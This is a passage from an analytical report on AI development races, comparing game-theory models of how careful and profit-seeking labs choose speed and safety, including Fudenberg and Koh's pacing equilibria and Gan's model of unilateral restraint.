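A total-harm lab does the reverse. It runs at 44.4 against 22.2 and wins two thirds of the time. The chance that its own systems cause a disaster rises to 3.3%, but total risk falls to 8.3%. Someone who compared the two labs only by the risk from their own systems would therefore prefer the one that raised total risk.

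In the output market, the two objectives led to different choices only when the careful firm moved first. In the race, they lead to different choices even when both labs move at the same time, because the careful lab's speed affects the rival's chance of winning.

Oehmke and Opp (2021), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, draw nearly the same distinction for investors. In their model, an entrepreneur needs outside money and can produce cleanly or dirtily, with dirty production earning more. Ordinary investors have plenty of capital and will finance either method. A socially responsible fund subtracts social costs from its financial return, and the distinction concerns which costs it counts.

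Under a narrow mandate, the fund counts only the social costs of firms it has invested in, so it can avoid those costs by not investing in dirty firms. A dirty firm then raises the same money from ordinary investors on the same terms, and the fund's refusal to invest has no effect. Under a broad mandate, the fund counts a firm's social costs whether or not it has invested, so it is willing to take a financial loss to get the firm to produce cleanly. In a later version, Oehmke and Opp (2024) call the broad mandate an impact mandate and describe it as essentially consequentialist. They place the narrow mandate closer to a notion of direct responsibility.

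An own-harm lab has a narrow mandate, and a total-harm lab has a broad one. A narrow mandate is worse in the race than in the capital market. A fund with a narrow mandate has no effect because the firm it turns away does what it would have done anyway, whereas an own-harm lab does damage because the prize it gives up goes to a rival that builds a more dangerous system.

The narrow fund gives up no return, whereas both kinds of careful lab in the race earn 22.2 instead of 25. The own-harm lab earns less because it wins too seldom, and the total-harm lab because it spends too much. The rival earns 44.4 against an own-harm lab and 11.1 against a total-harm lab. Because a careful lab gives up profit, it raises the question of who would fund it. Oehmke and Opp find that a fund with an impact mandate can't attract small investors who care only about their own payoffs, because each would leave the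 sacrifice to the others.

A broad mandate can also justify uncomfortable choices. Oehmke and Opp's fund may do best by investing in a heavily polluting industry, because the relevant measure is how much pollution its money prevents. A lab can similarly defend building a technology it fears by pointing to what a rival would have built instead. The argument is valid if the lab is right about the counterfactual. The fund's counterfactual is what the firm would have emitted without its money, and the lab's is g, which the lab may overestimate.

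### When the own-harm lab does better

The case against the own-harm objective depends on k being small. If pace itself is dangerous, an own-harm lab has a second reason to slow down. If the lab counts any disaster that follows its own victory, including the part of the risk due to pace, then with k = 0.002 it slows almost to a stop, at 2.0, and the rival slows to 12.2. Total risk falls from 20% to 16.4%, a larger drop than the total-harm lab achieves.

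This seems paradoxical, since the total-harm lab is the one trying to reduce total risk. But it takes the rival's speed as given and doesn't expect the rival to slow down as the race becomes less close, so it underestimates how much its own restraint reduces risk. The own-harm lab isn't trying to slow the rival either, but it slows down so much that the rival slows down more too.

An own-harm lab always runs slower than a profit-seeker. As before, running slower lowers total risk if kV is greater than g and raises it if g is greater.

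### A lab with no profit motive

The careful lab so far has wanted the prize for its own sake, and this does a lot to keep it in the race. Some people might expect a lab to be safer without that motive. Suppose it gives no weight to the prize and cares only about the total probability of disaster and the cost of its own speed. Its stake is then Dg instead of V + Dg, and the ratio of speeds becomes

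x₀/x₁ = (Dg/V)/(1 + Dk).

This is above 1 only if D(g − kV) is greater than V. The safety gap must exceed kV by enough, and disaster must be bad enough, for the lab's fear of the rival winning to fully replace the missing profit motive.

With D = 1,000, g = 0.10 and k = 0, the two sides are equal, and the lab runs at 25, as fast as a profit-seeker, even though it has no interest in the prize. With k = 0.0005, the lab outruns its rival only if D is above 2,000. At D = 1,000 it runs at 16 against the rival's 24, and risk rises from 12.5% to 13%. Because g is greater than kV here, the world would be safer if the careful lab won more often, but the lab has no commercial reason to run faster, and its concern about disaster isn't enough by itself to make it do so.

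The table collects these cases. Each cell gives the careful lab's speed, the rival's speed and the probability of disaster.

| What the careful lab maximises | k = 0 | k = 0.0005 | k = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 25, 25, 10% | 25, 25, 12.5% | 25, 25, 20% |
| Profit minus own harm | 11.1, 22.2, 11.7% | 6.3, 18.8, 13.8% | 2.0, 12.2, 16.4% |
| Profit minus total harm | 44.4, 22.2, 8.3% | 32.7, 24.5, 12.1% | 16, 24, 19% |
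| Minus total harm and the cost of speed | 25, 25, 10% | 16, 24, 13% | 6.3, 18.8, 17.5% |

In the middle column, the commercially minded total-harm lab is the only one of the three harm-averse labs that reduces risk. In the last column, it reduces risk the least. Removing a careful lab's profit motive therefore helps if the main danger is the pace of development, but hurts if the main danger is that the wrong lab wins.

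### A model in which every team dislikes losing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, model a race in which teams choose how careful to be and have no separate choice of speed. Each team has a level of capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster.

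A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with e = 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret e = 0.4 to mean that a firm regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

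In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. Against this, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and those wins are now less safe. The two effects balance when

safety = μ/(en),

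or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and disaster is as likely as not. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety. With five teams and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams and full enmity, the probability of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is barely ahead has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify this for states racing to build a dangerous military technology. States that learn about their rivals may also find that their capabilities are far apart, in which case they compete less. Shared information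 is therefore less risky than information each side keeps private, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

Enmity resembles the term Dg in the illustration, since both make a team willing to give up more to stop someone else from winning. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team has the same enmity and none has safer technology, so racing harder reduces safety with no benefit to the world. In the illustration, only one lab has the extra motive, and the world is safer when it wins. If its wins were not actually safer, its motive would have the same effect as enmity.

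Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could differ between teams, but they don't pursue it. Their argument for the case where all capabilities are public suggests what would happen. The most capable team always wins, and it takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. If the capability gap between them is 0.2, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level 0.2 below the leader's to win, which it will do only if it minds losing enough. The leader's safety is therefore 0.2/e, where e is the runner-up's enmity. This gives a safety level of 0.2 if the runner-up has full enmity and 0.5 if its enmity is 0.4.

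In that model, a lab that is content to see others succeed does the most good in second place, because the leader has less to fear from it. The leader's own enmity makes no difference. This is nearly the reverse of the illustration with k = 0, where the careful lab does good by winning.

Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a windfall clause as a way to lower every firm's enmity. Under the clause, firms promise to give part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the firms value those causes as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity halves. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety would double to 0.4.

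### How far the illustration can be trusted

The result above that a well-informed total-harm lab never raises the risk fails once there is more than one rival. Suppose there are n rivals, all equally dangerous. The careful lab still runs slower than they do whenever kV is greater than g, because it takes their speeds as given. But its restraint lowers total risk only if kV is greater than n times g. When the careful lab slows down, a single rival has less reason to hurry because nobody is close behind it, but several rivals still have to beat one another, and they speed up to compete for the chance of winning that the careful lab gave up.

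With k = 0.002 again and two rivals, each lab would run at 22.2 if all three were profit-seekers. When one is the careful lab, it slows to 8.2, its rivals speed up to 24.5 each, and risk stays at exactly 25%. With three rivals, the careful lab stops completely. Its rivals each speed up from 18.75 to 22.2, and risk rises from 27.5% to 28.3%, even though the industry as a whole is slower.

The labs also choose their speeds once, at the same time. If the careful lab could commit to a speed before its rival chose, it would pick a more extreme one, whether high or low. With k = 0.0005, it would run at 56.25, the rival would drop to 18.75, and risk would be 11.3%. With k = 0.002, it would stay out and the rival would have almost no need to hurry, so risk would be 15%. The 15% figure is too optimistic because it assumes that no third lab steps in and that the rival gains nothing by finishing early.

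Real races last for years, and labs can change course along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race as a series of rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions or skips them. The risk of disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped them, and a team that skips them may be found out and lose its market. A lab's position in the race can matter too, but in the illustration no lab starts ahead or behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy risky technology, a state that is behind doesn't use the technology before catching up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable.

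The model also keeps each lab's level of care fixed. The rival's systems are exactly 10 percentage points more dangerous however the race goes, and the careful lab's precautions don't slow it down. Armstrong and colleagues assume instead that every bit of safety slows a team down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a rival's care stays the same. Its participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and, as the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices.

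With k = 0.0005, a careful lab reduces risk from 12.5% to 12.1% by pulling ahead. That benefit would disappear if being left behind made the rival cut corners, so that g rose from 0.10 to just under 0.11. A careful lab that slows down, however, might do more good than the illustration suggests, because a rival with a comfortable lead could take more care.

Finally, both labs in the model know g and k, but nobody running a real lab does. The careful lab should run faster than its rival if g is above a critical value that depends on k, and slower if g is below it. With k = 0.0005, the critical value is 0.05, so an estimated gap of 6 percentage points would lead the lab to run faster, and an estimate of 4 would lead it to run slower.

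## The view that a careful lab slows the industry

The rival in the race illustration ignores the danger, so the careful lab can influence it only by changing how close the race is. A real rival would want to avoid a catastrophe that harmed everyone, because it would also end the rival's business. The case for restraint starts from that shared interest. If a careful lab can help its rivals avoid such a catastrophe, it doesn't have to make them care about humanity.

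In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written the same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask under what conditions firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

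### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, two firms develop AI, and each chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A firm's capability is its accumulated progress and never falls. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI. It rises at a constant rate below 1, whatever the firms do.

The risk of catastrophe depends on the frontier, which is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a catastrophe can happen at any time, and its probability per unit of time (the catastrophe hazard) either stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

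The race in Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and firms earn profit continuously. A firm earns more the more capable it is and the less capable its rival is. One more unit of its own capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and one more unit of its rival's lowers it by a proportion β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is to avoid disaster.

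Under the racing strategy, a firm always runs at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position. Two firms that are level and exactly on the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If they are level and slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, and if they are too far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may keep racing for a while, but unless it does better by racing forever, it eventually holds back and lets its rival draw level.

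A leader that holds back therefore loses its lead. A profit-seeking firm can weigh that loss against the danger it avoids. A lab that believes its rival is more dangerous has another reason to keep the lead. The model leaves this reason out, because the hazard depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety, not on which firm is at the frontier. In the race illustration's terms, the model sets the safety gap g to zero.

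### Three levels of risk

Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger to one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual hazard. Two cutoffs determine what the firms can do:

lower cutoff = (1 − speed of safety) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − speed of safety) × α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth the risk to both firms. Permanent pacing is then impossible, because either firm can race and get at least as much as it would from joint racing, whatever the other does.

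The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up when it alone slows to the speed of safety. If the hazard exceeds this cutoff, a leader gains by holding the frontier at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows. Pacing is then the only one of the two strategies that is an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, pacing together from a level start is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit and racing together is worth 0.345, so both firms would be 16% better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races throughout gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. Slowing down alone lowers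 its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race.

So in the middle range, a firm will race if it expects its rival to race, but it can slow down if it expects its rival to reciprocate.

Higher risk, greater patience and faster safety progress all favour pacing. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep to the speed of safety would give up little growth. A careful lab might therefore also restrain its industry by doing safety research and giving the results away, although Fudenberg and Koh hold the speed of safety fixed and don't study this. Faster safety progress wouldn't guarantee restraint, however. If the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed.

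The firms also have to start the pause early. In the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two equally capable firms prefer a joint pause to a race only if they are less than about 0.06 units of capability above safety. Progress of that size would raise a firm's own profit by about 13%. If the gap is larger, the firms would have to wait too long for safety, forgoing growth while existing systems remain dangerous.

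### Why a firm can afford to pause

In this model, if one firm pauses and its rival presses ahead (the usual objection to pausing alone), the rival controls the frontier and so decides how much danger it faces. It will take only the risks that are in its own interest. Since a disaster would end both firms' profits, the rival's caution also protects the firm that paused.

Fudenberg and Koh turn this into a guarantee by working backwards. At some late date, a firm that is level with its rival on the threshold can secure at least the value of racing. At an earlier date, it can secure a higher payoff by pausing and letting its rival decide when to move towards that point. At a still earlier date, the roles reverse, and the rival can pause knowing that the first firm has this better option to protect. Repeating the argument gives a minimum payoff for both firms in every equilibrium, including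 those sustained by elaborate threats. This minimum limits the risk the firms can take and so caps the probability of disaster by any date. The cap holds when the firms start level on the threshold, safety advances at more than half the maximum speed, and the firms discount the future at a rate above α.

The guarantee doesn't make the rival stop at the threshold. The rival may go somewhat past it if the extra profit justifies the risk to itself. Profit-seeking firms can also cooperate in ways more dangerous than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium for more patient firms in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. People outside the market bear the risk during both firms' turns and get none of the profit.

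### If only one firm counts the harm to everyone

Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that if their firms counted any of society's losses from a disaster, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which both firms always race. They don't model a market in which only one firm counts those losses. The analysis below is an inference from their formulas, using the numbers above and assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

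If the careful firm counts a social loss proportional to its own lost profits, in addition to those profits, it acts as if the hazard were higher. When the true hazard is 0.9, a social loss one ninth as large as the firm's own loss is enough to raise the hazard it acts on to the upper cutoff of 1. A lab that thought a catastrophe ten times worse than losing its business would be far above that cutoff.

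If the careful firm is ahead, it slows to the speed at which safety progresses, even when it expects its rival to keep racing. The rival catches up at the threshold, where both firms can start moving at that speed. Two profit-seeking firms that each expected the other to race would have missed this chance. If the careful firm is level with a racing rival or behind it, slowing down achieves nothing, because the rival sets the frontier.

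Once the firms are level, the careful one has to be willing to race in order to keep the profit-seeker from racing. A profit-seeker that paces alongside the careful firm earns 0.4 per unit of current profit. If the careful firm would keep pacing regardless, the profit-seeker could race ahead alone and earn 0.417. If the careful firm would respond by racing, the profit-seeker would get only 0.345, so it does better by pacing. In the middle range, a promise of restraint can therefore work only if it is conditional on the profit-seeker's restraint.

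| True hazard | Two profit-seekers | One careful firm and one profit-seeker (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race | The profit-seeker races, and the careful firm can only delay the danger while it leads |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both may race or both may pace | A careful leader makes pacing more likely if it would respond to racing by racing |
| Above 1 | Both can pace | The profit-seeker paces even if the careful firm would never retaliate |

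The threat to race is credible in this model because a firm that only keeps level with its rival adds no danger. The frontier would be just as far ahead of safety without it. In the race illustration, by contrast, every lab's speed adds k to the danger, so carrying out the threat would make a disaster more likely. A rival might doubt that a lab so worried about catastrophe would follow through.

The bottom of the hazard range can also be dangerous, because "low" means low compared with the profit from growing faster. A firm's shareholders could accept a hazard that would appall everyone else, and at that level one careful firm can gain only a little time. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader starts 0.1 units ahead. If it keeps to the speed of safety, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and a rival that prefers to race sets the frontier from then on.

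### What rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen the other's capability immediately, but real labs build and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a model and when that model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival.

A firm that breaks away from pacing now builds up a lead before its rival notices. The lead is permanent, because both firms have the same top speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the constant hazard of 0.9, pacing lasts only if the rival would respond within about 0.61 units of time. In that time a racing firm could raise its own profit about 3.4-fold if its rival stood still. The limit is shorter when the firms see less danger in racing. At a hazard of 0.6 it is 0.09 units, enough for a rise of only 19%.

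When capabilities are hidden, a hazard above the upper cutoff no longer rules out racing. Pacing can persist at any lag, but joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, under the weaker definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case.

They suggest that an evaluator embedded in a lab, such as the research organisation METR, could reveal internal progress before deployment and so shorten the lag. A lab can adopt this arrangement by itself, and its rival would then have less reason to fear a secret sprint. However, the lab would still not know whether its rival was sprinting.

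In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness can backfire if states turn out to be closely matched, but states choose their level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see throughout the race, and pacing in the middle range depends on this ability. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to calm labs that can change course quickly than labs already committed to a final push.

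### A cautious entrant

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the closest published treatment of a careful lab joining a race. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at human level or above. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

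When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

An example with invented figures shows why firms don't stop. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it works, that a disaster does 60 worth of harm to every firm whoever causes it, and that the winner's system causes a disaster 70% of the time. The winner's expected payoff is 30 − 42 = −12, while a firm that loses to an equally reckless rival expects −42. Every firm would prefer that nobody finished, which is worth 0, but none can bring that about alone, so each tries to win. If the probability of disaster were below 62.5%, a firm would rather win than have nobody finish. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, adding firms pushes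 the industry across a similar threshold.

More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk once it arrives reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, additional resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then fund safety as well as capability. Generous funding for a careful lab might therefore help in a market of two or three labs but do less good, or even harm, in a crowded one.

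The most direct case for restraint, in the same article, is that if one company can credibly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This seems to conflict with the inference above, in which a profit-seeker overtakes a firm that paces unconditionally. The conclusions probably differ because they assume different rewards. When the first firm to finish takes a single large prize, a slower competitor makes the race less close, so the others can take more care without giving up much chance of winning. When profit keeps rising with capability, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with a comfortable lead still earns more by extending it. A rival's reaction to a promise of restraint therefore depends on which kind of reward it expects.

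Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include cautious public entry among the policies that can improve welfare "in some environments". UChicago Harris describes this as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Such a project resembles the welfare-minded state enterprise of mixed oligopoly theory. Conclusions about it apply less certainly to a private lab, which has to raise money from investors who want a return.

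A careful lab's entry also adds a firm, and in this model more firms usually mean more danger. Entry takes some of the chance of winning away from more dangerous labs, but it also raises total speed. In the race illustration, with n equally dangerous rivals whose level of care is fixed, the careful lab's entry lowers the probability of disaster only if ng is greater than kV.

With two rivals, V = 100, D = 1,000 and g = 0.10 as before, and k = 0.0015, each rival runs at 25 without the careful lab, and the probability of disaster is 22.5%. When the careful lab enters at a speed of 14.2, its rivals slow to 23.7 each. Total speed rises from 50 to 61.5, but the probability of disaster falls to 21.9%. So a cautious entrant can slow each of its rivals and make disaster slightly less likely, even as the industry as a whole speeds up. The probability would be lower still, at 21.7%, if the careful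 lab ran as fast as a profit-seeker, so the improvement doesn't come from its slowness.

If k is 0.002, the two effects cancel and the probability of disaster is 25% with or without the careful lab. In that case, the lab's entry is worthwhile only if it makes the rivals more careful as well as slower. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model allows this because its firms choose how much to spend on safety.

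### Self-interest and a moratorium

Some researchers think self-interest could lead governments to go beyond pacing AI development and pause it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each decide whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none. A catastrophe harms both states, and the harm can outweigh the value of winning.

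The stable outcomes depend on that cost, how far ahead the leading state is, how much the winner gains over the loser and how uncertain the technology is. Both states pause whatever the other does if the cost is high enough, and both race if it is low enough. In between, both may prefer a mutual pause but race because neither trusts the other.

A simplified version, worked out for this report, gives rough magnitudes. Suppose two equally capable states value victory at 1 and defeat at 0, a state that races against a paused rival is certain to beat it, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if either or both race. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from catastrophe, so it keeps to the pause if catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of victory, the threshold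 falls to 1.3. But if the other state is already racing, pausing means certain defeat and leaves the risk at 15%, so the state races however much it fears catastrophe.

A large lead can change that. In Roussel and colleagues' fourth outcome, the leader is confident enough of winning to pause, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A careful lab that is well ahead could face the same response from a competitor. The laggard in Fudenberg and Koh's model also races, but under the pacing strategy it stops once it has caught up, because it expects the leader to keep cooperating and can see whether the leader does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so they have no later chance to cooperate.

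Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, citing expert statements and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is reasonable evidence about the public, but weaker evidence about the people who decide how fast to build, who might gain more from winning than the average citizen would. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

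*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also argues that advocates of racing, who often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, overestimate the benefits. If the paper is right, a lab that holds back gives its rivals one less reason to hurry. However, a model published by RAND, which compares the perceived benefits of moving first with the perceived risks, suggests that incentives will continue to favour accelerated development.

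Although these arguments reach different conclusions, they are all consistent with the idea that racing can be rational when the expected gain is large and the expected harm to the racer is small. They differ in their assumptions about how decision-makers see that gain and harm, which is hard to settle with a model.

### The race to the top

A careful lab might also restrain its rivals by example. If a frontier lab adopts a safety practice, and customers and recruits come to expect it, rivals may follow to avoid looking careless. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it meant setting an example that pushes other companies to do the right thing, so that all of them could be the good company and not only Anthropic.

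In the race illustration, successful imitation shrinks the safety gap g. Suppose there is one rival, k = 0.0005, and the rival copies enough to halve the gap from 0.10 to 0.05. The probability of disaster falls from 12.1% to 10%. The careful lab has less to fear from losing, so it slows from 32.7 to 25, and total speed falls from 57.1 to 50. Imitation can therefore slow an industry even if the rival never intends to slow down.

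But this argument justifies racing only if the lab has to be at or near the frontier to influence its rivals. Some practices can spread without a frontier lab. For example, a university can publish a method for inspecting a model's internals, and any developer can use it. The case for being at the frontier is stronger when a practice applies only to the most capable systems, or when rivals doubt that a company can adopt it and still succeed commercially.

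Staying at the frontier can also reduce safety by more than the careful lab's example improves it. With two rivals and a stronger pace effect, k = 0.004, the probability of disaster is 35% if the careful lab stays out and 38.3% if it races as fast as they do. The rivals would have to halve the safety gap by imitating the lab just to bring the probability back to 35%. With k = 0.002, the two probabilities are equal without any imitation, so even modest imitation would make racing safer than staying out.

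Rivals are most likely to copy practices that put them at little disadvantage. A rival can publish a safety policy or test results with hardly any loss of speed. If doing so makes its systems safer, g falls, but the danger from the pace of development remains. When a lab holds back a model for months until it passes a test, however, a rival that refuses to do the same gains ground. Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs suggest that at a low hazard the rival races whatever the leader does, and that in the middle range it matches the delay only if it expects the leader to keep its word and can check that it has.

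Safety practices are harder to check than released products. Two labs can publish the same policy and apply it with very different rigour, and the difference may not show until something goes wrong. But rivals can see the careful lab's speed in every release. If it stays at the frontier by releasing stronger models sooner, they may follow that example.

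## The view that one lab's restraint changes little without a common rule

Rivals may also ignore a careful lab's example. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that an AI company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. They write that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. If they are right, it hardly matters how much a safety-motivated lab fears a catastrophe, and only a common rule limiting every lab's development speed would slow the industry.

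In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint achieves when it binds every lab.

### Research, safety and time

Three labs each own a growing stock of computing power, or compute, and divide it among three uses. Capability research produces stronger models, safety research makes models less dangerous, and the rest of the compute serves customers. Each lab chooses its research share once and keeps to it. Safety research always gets 5%, so any compute a lab takes out of capability research goes to customers.

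The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that put half their compute into research finish it in 18 months. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second about 3, because compute doubles every six months and stronger models do research faster.

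A lab that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute arrives after 22.1 months, rather than the 36 one might expect. Halving research compute slows progress by only about 30%, and a delayed lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

Delay can reduce the danger because it gives safety knowledge time to build up. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the 5% of compute set aside for safety produces the other half. A year of learning at this rate cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also runs dangerous models for longer at each level of capability. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and there would be no reason to slow the labs, even through a common rule.

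### The price of a month

Gan adds up the catastrophe hazard over the whole takeoff period. A total of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance. He defines the hurdle as the smallest reduction in this total for which a lab will accept one more month of delay.

Delaying profits by a month costs 0.25% of their value at a discount rate of 3% a year. This is the whole cost when a common rule delays all three labs together, because none falls behind the others. The labs gain from the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025.

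A lab that delays alone lowers only the danger from its own systems, which is a third of the total. For its delay to offset the 0.25%, a month of delay by all three labs would have to remove 0.75%.

The lone lab also falls behind in the contest for the prize. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times the business each lab keeps if there is no disaster. In a level race, arriving a month later lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 2.5% of its expected earnings. The month now costs 2.75%, and the lab's own third of the reduction has to cover all of it:

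3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

Gan rounds this to 8.3% a month, 33 times the common rule's hurdle. He attributes 7.5 points of the 8-point difference to the contest and 0.5 to the shared hazard, which is part of the race externality.

To see how much each force matters for the outcome, Gan removes them one at a time.

| Who decides, and what they count | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff catastrophe probability |
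|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab, with the contest and a third of the hazard | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab, with the contest but counting its own hazard in full | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Each lab, with a third of the hazard but no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that bears a third of the danger gives its gains from speed three times as much weight, relative to the danger, as a lab that bears all of it.

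Gan assumed, rather than measured, how decisive the contest is, choosing a value that makes racing labs put half their compute into research. At that share, a month of joint delay would remove 8.3% of hazard. Discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75%, and the rest is attributed to the contest because of the value he chose. An outside observer would see much the same behavior from labs that raced because they thought a disaster unlikely.

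Both forces would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry's frontier. Gan finds that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. He concedes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Immediate publication also requires every lab to take part, so it is no easier than a common rule for one lab to bring about alone.

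### One lab slows down

For his main experiment, Gan holds one lab at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research | Rivals' research | Catastrophe probability | If all three labs had the restrained share | Part of the common gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
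| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Most of the fall from 75% to 57% comes from the restrained lab's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50% research, Gan's formulas would give about 61%, so their slowing contributes only the last 4 points. They slow because the restrained lab is now about four years behind. Each rival expects to win half the time instead of a third, so it has more to lose from a disaster. By the same formulas, its hurdle falls from 8.25% to about 7.6%. (With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to mild restraint by speeding up.)

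The first lab to hold back achieves the least, because the others are dangerous enough to cause a disaster by themselves. Suppose labs cut their research to 0.06% one after another, while the rest stay at 50%. The first lowers the catastrophe probability by 14 percentage points, the second by 22 and the third by 34. A careful lab's restraint therefore achieves more if it makes others more likely to follow, and even more if they have already begun to hold back.

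Gan doesn't report what each lab earns in these cases, but it follows from his formulas. In the table, a lab's surviving business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, before adjusting for the chance of disaster and for delay.

| Case | Catastrophe probability | Each restrained lab | Each other lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | – | 0.48 |
| One lab goes to 0.06% | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
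| All three go to 0.06% | 6% | 1.59 | – |
| Two stay at 0.06%, the third returns to 5% | 19% | 0.80 | 2.72 |

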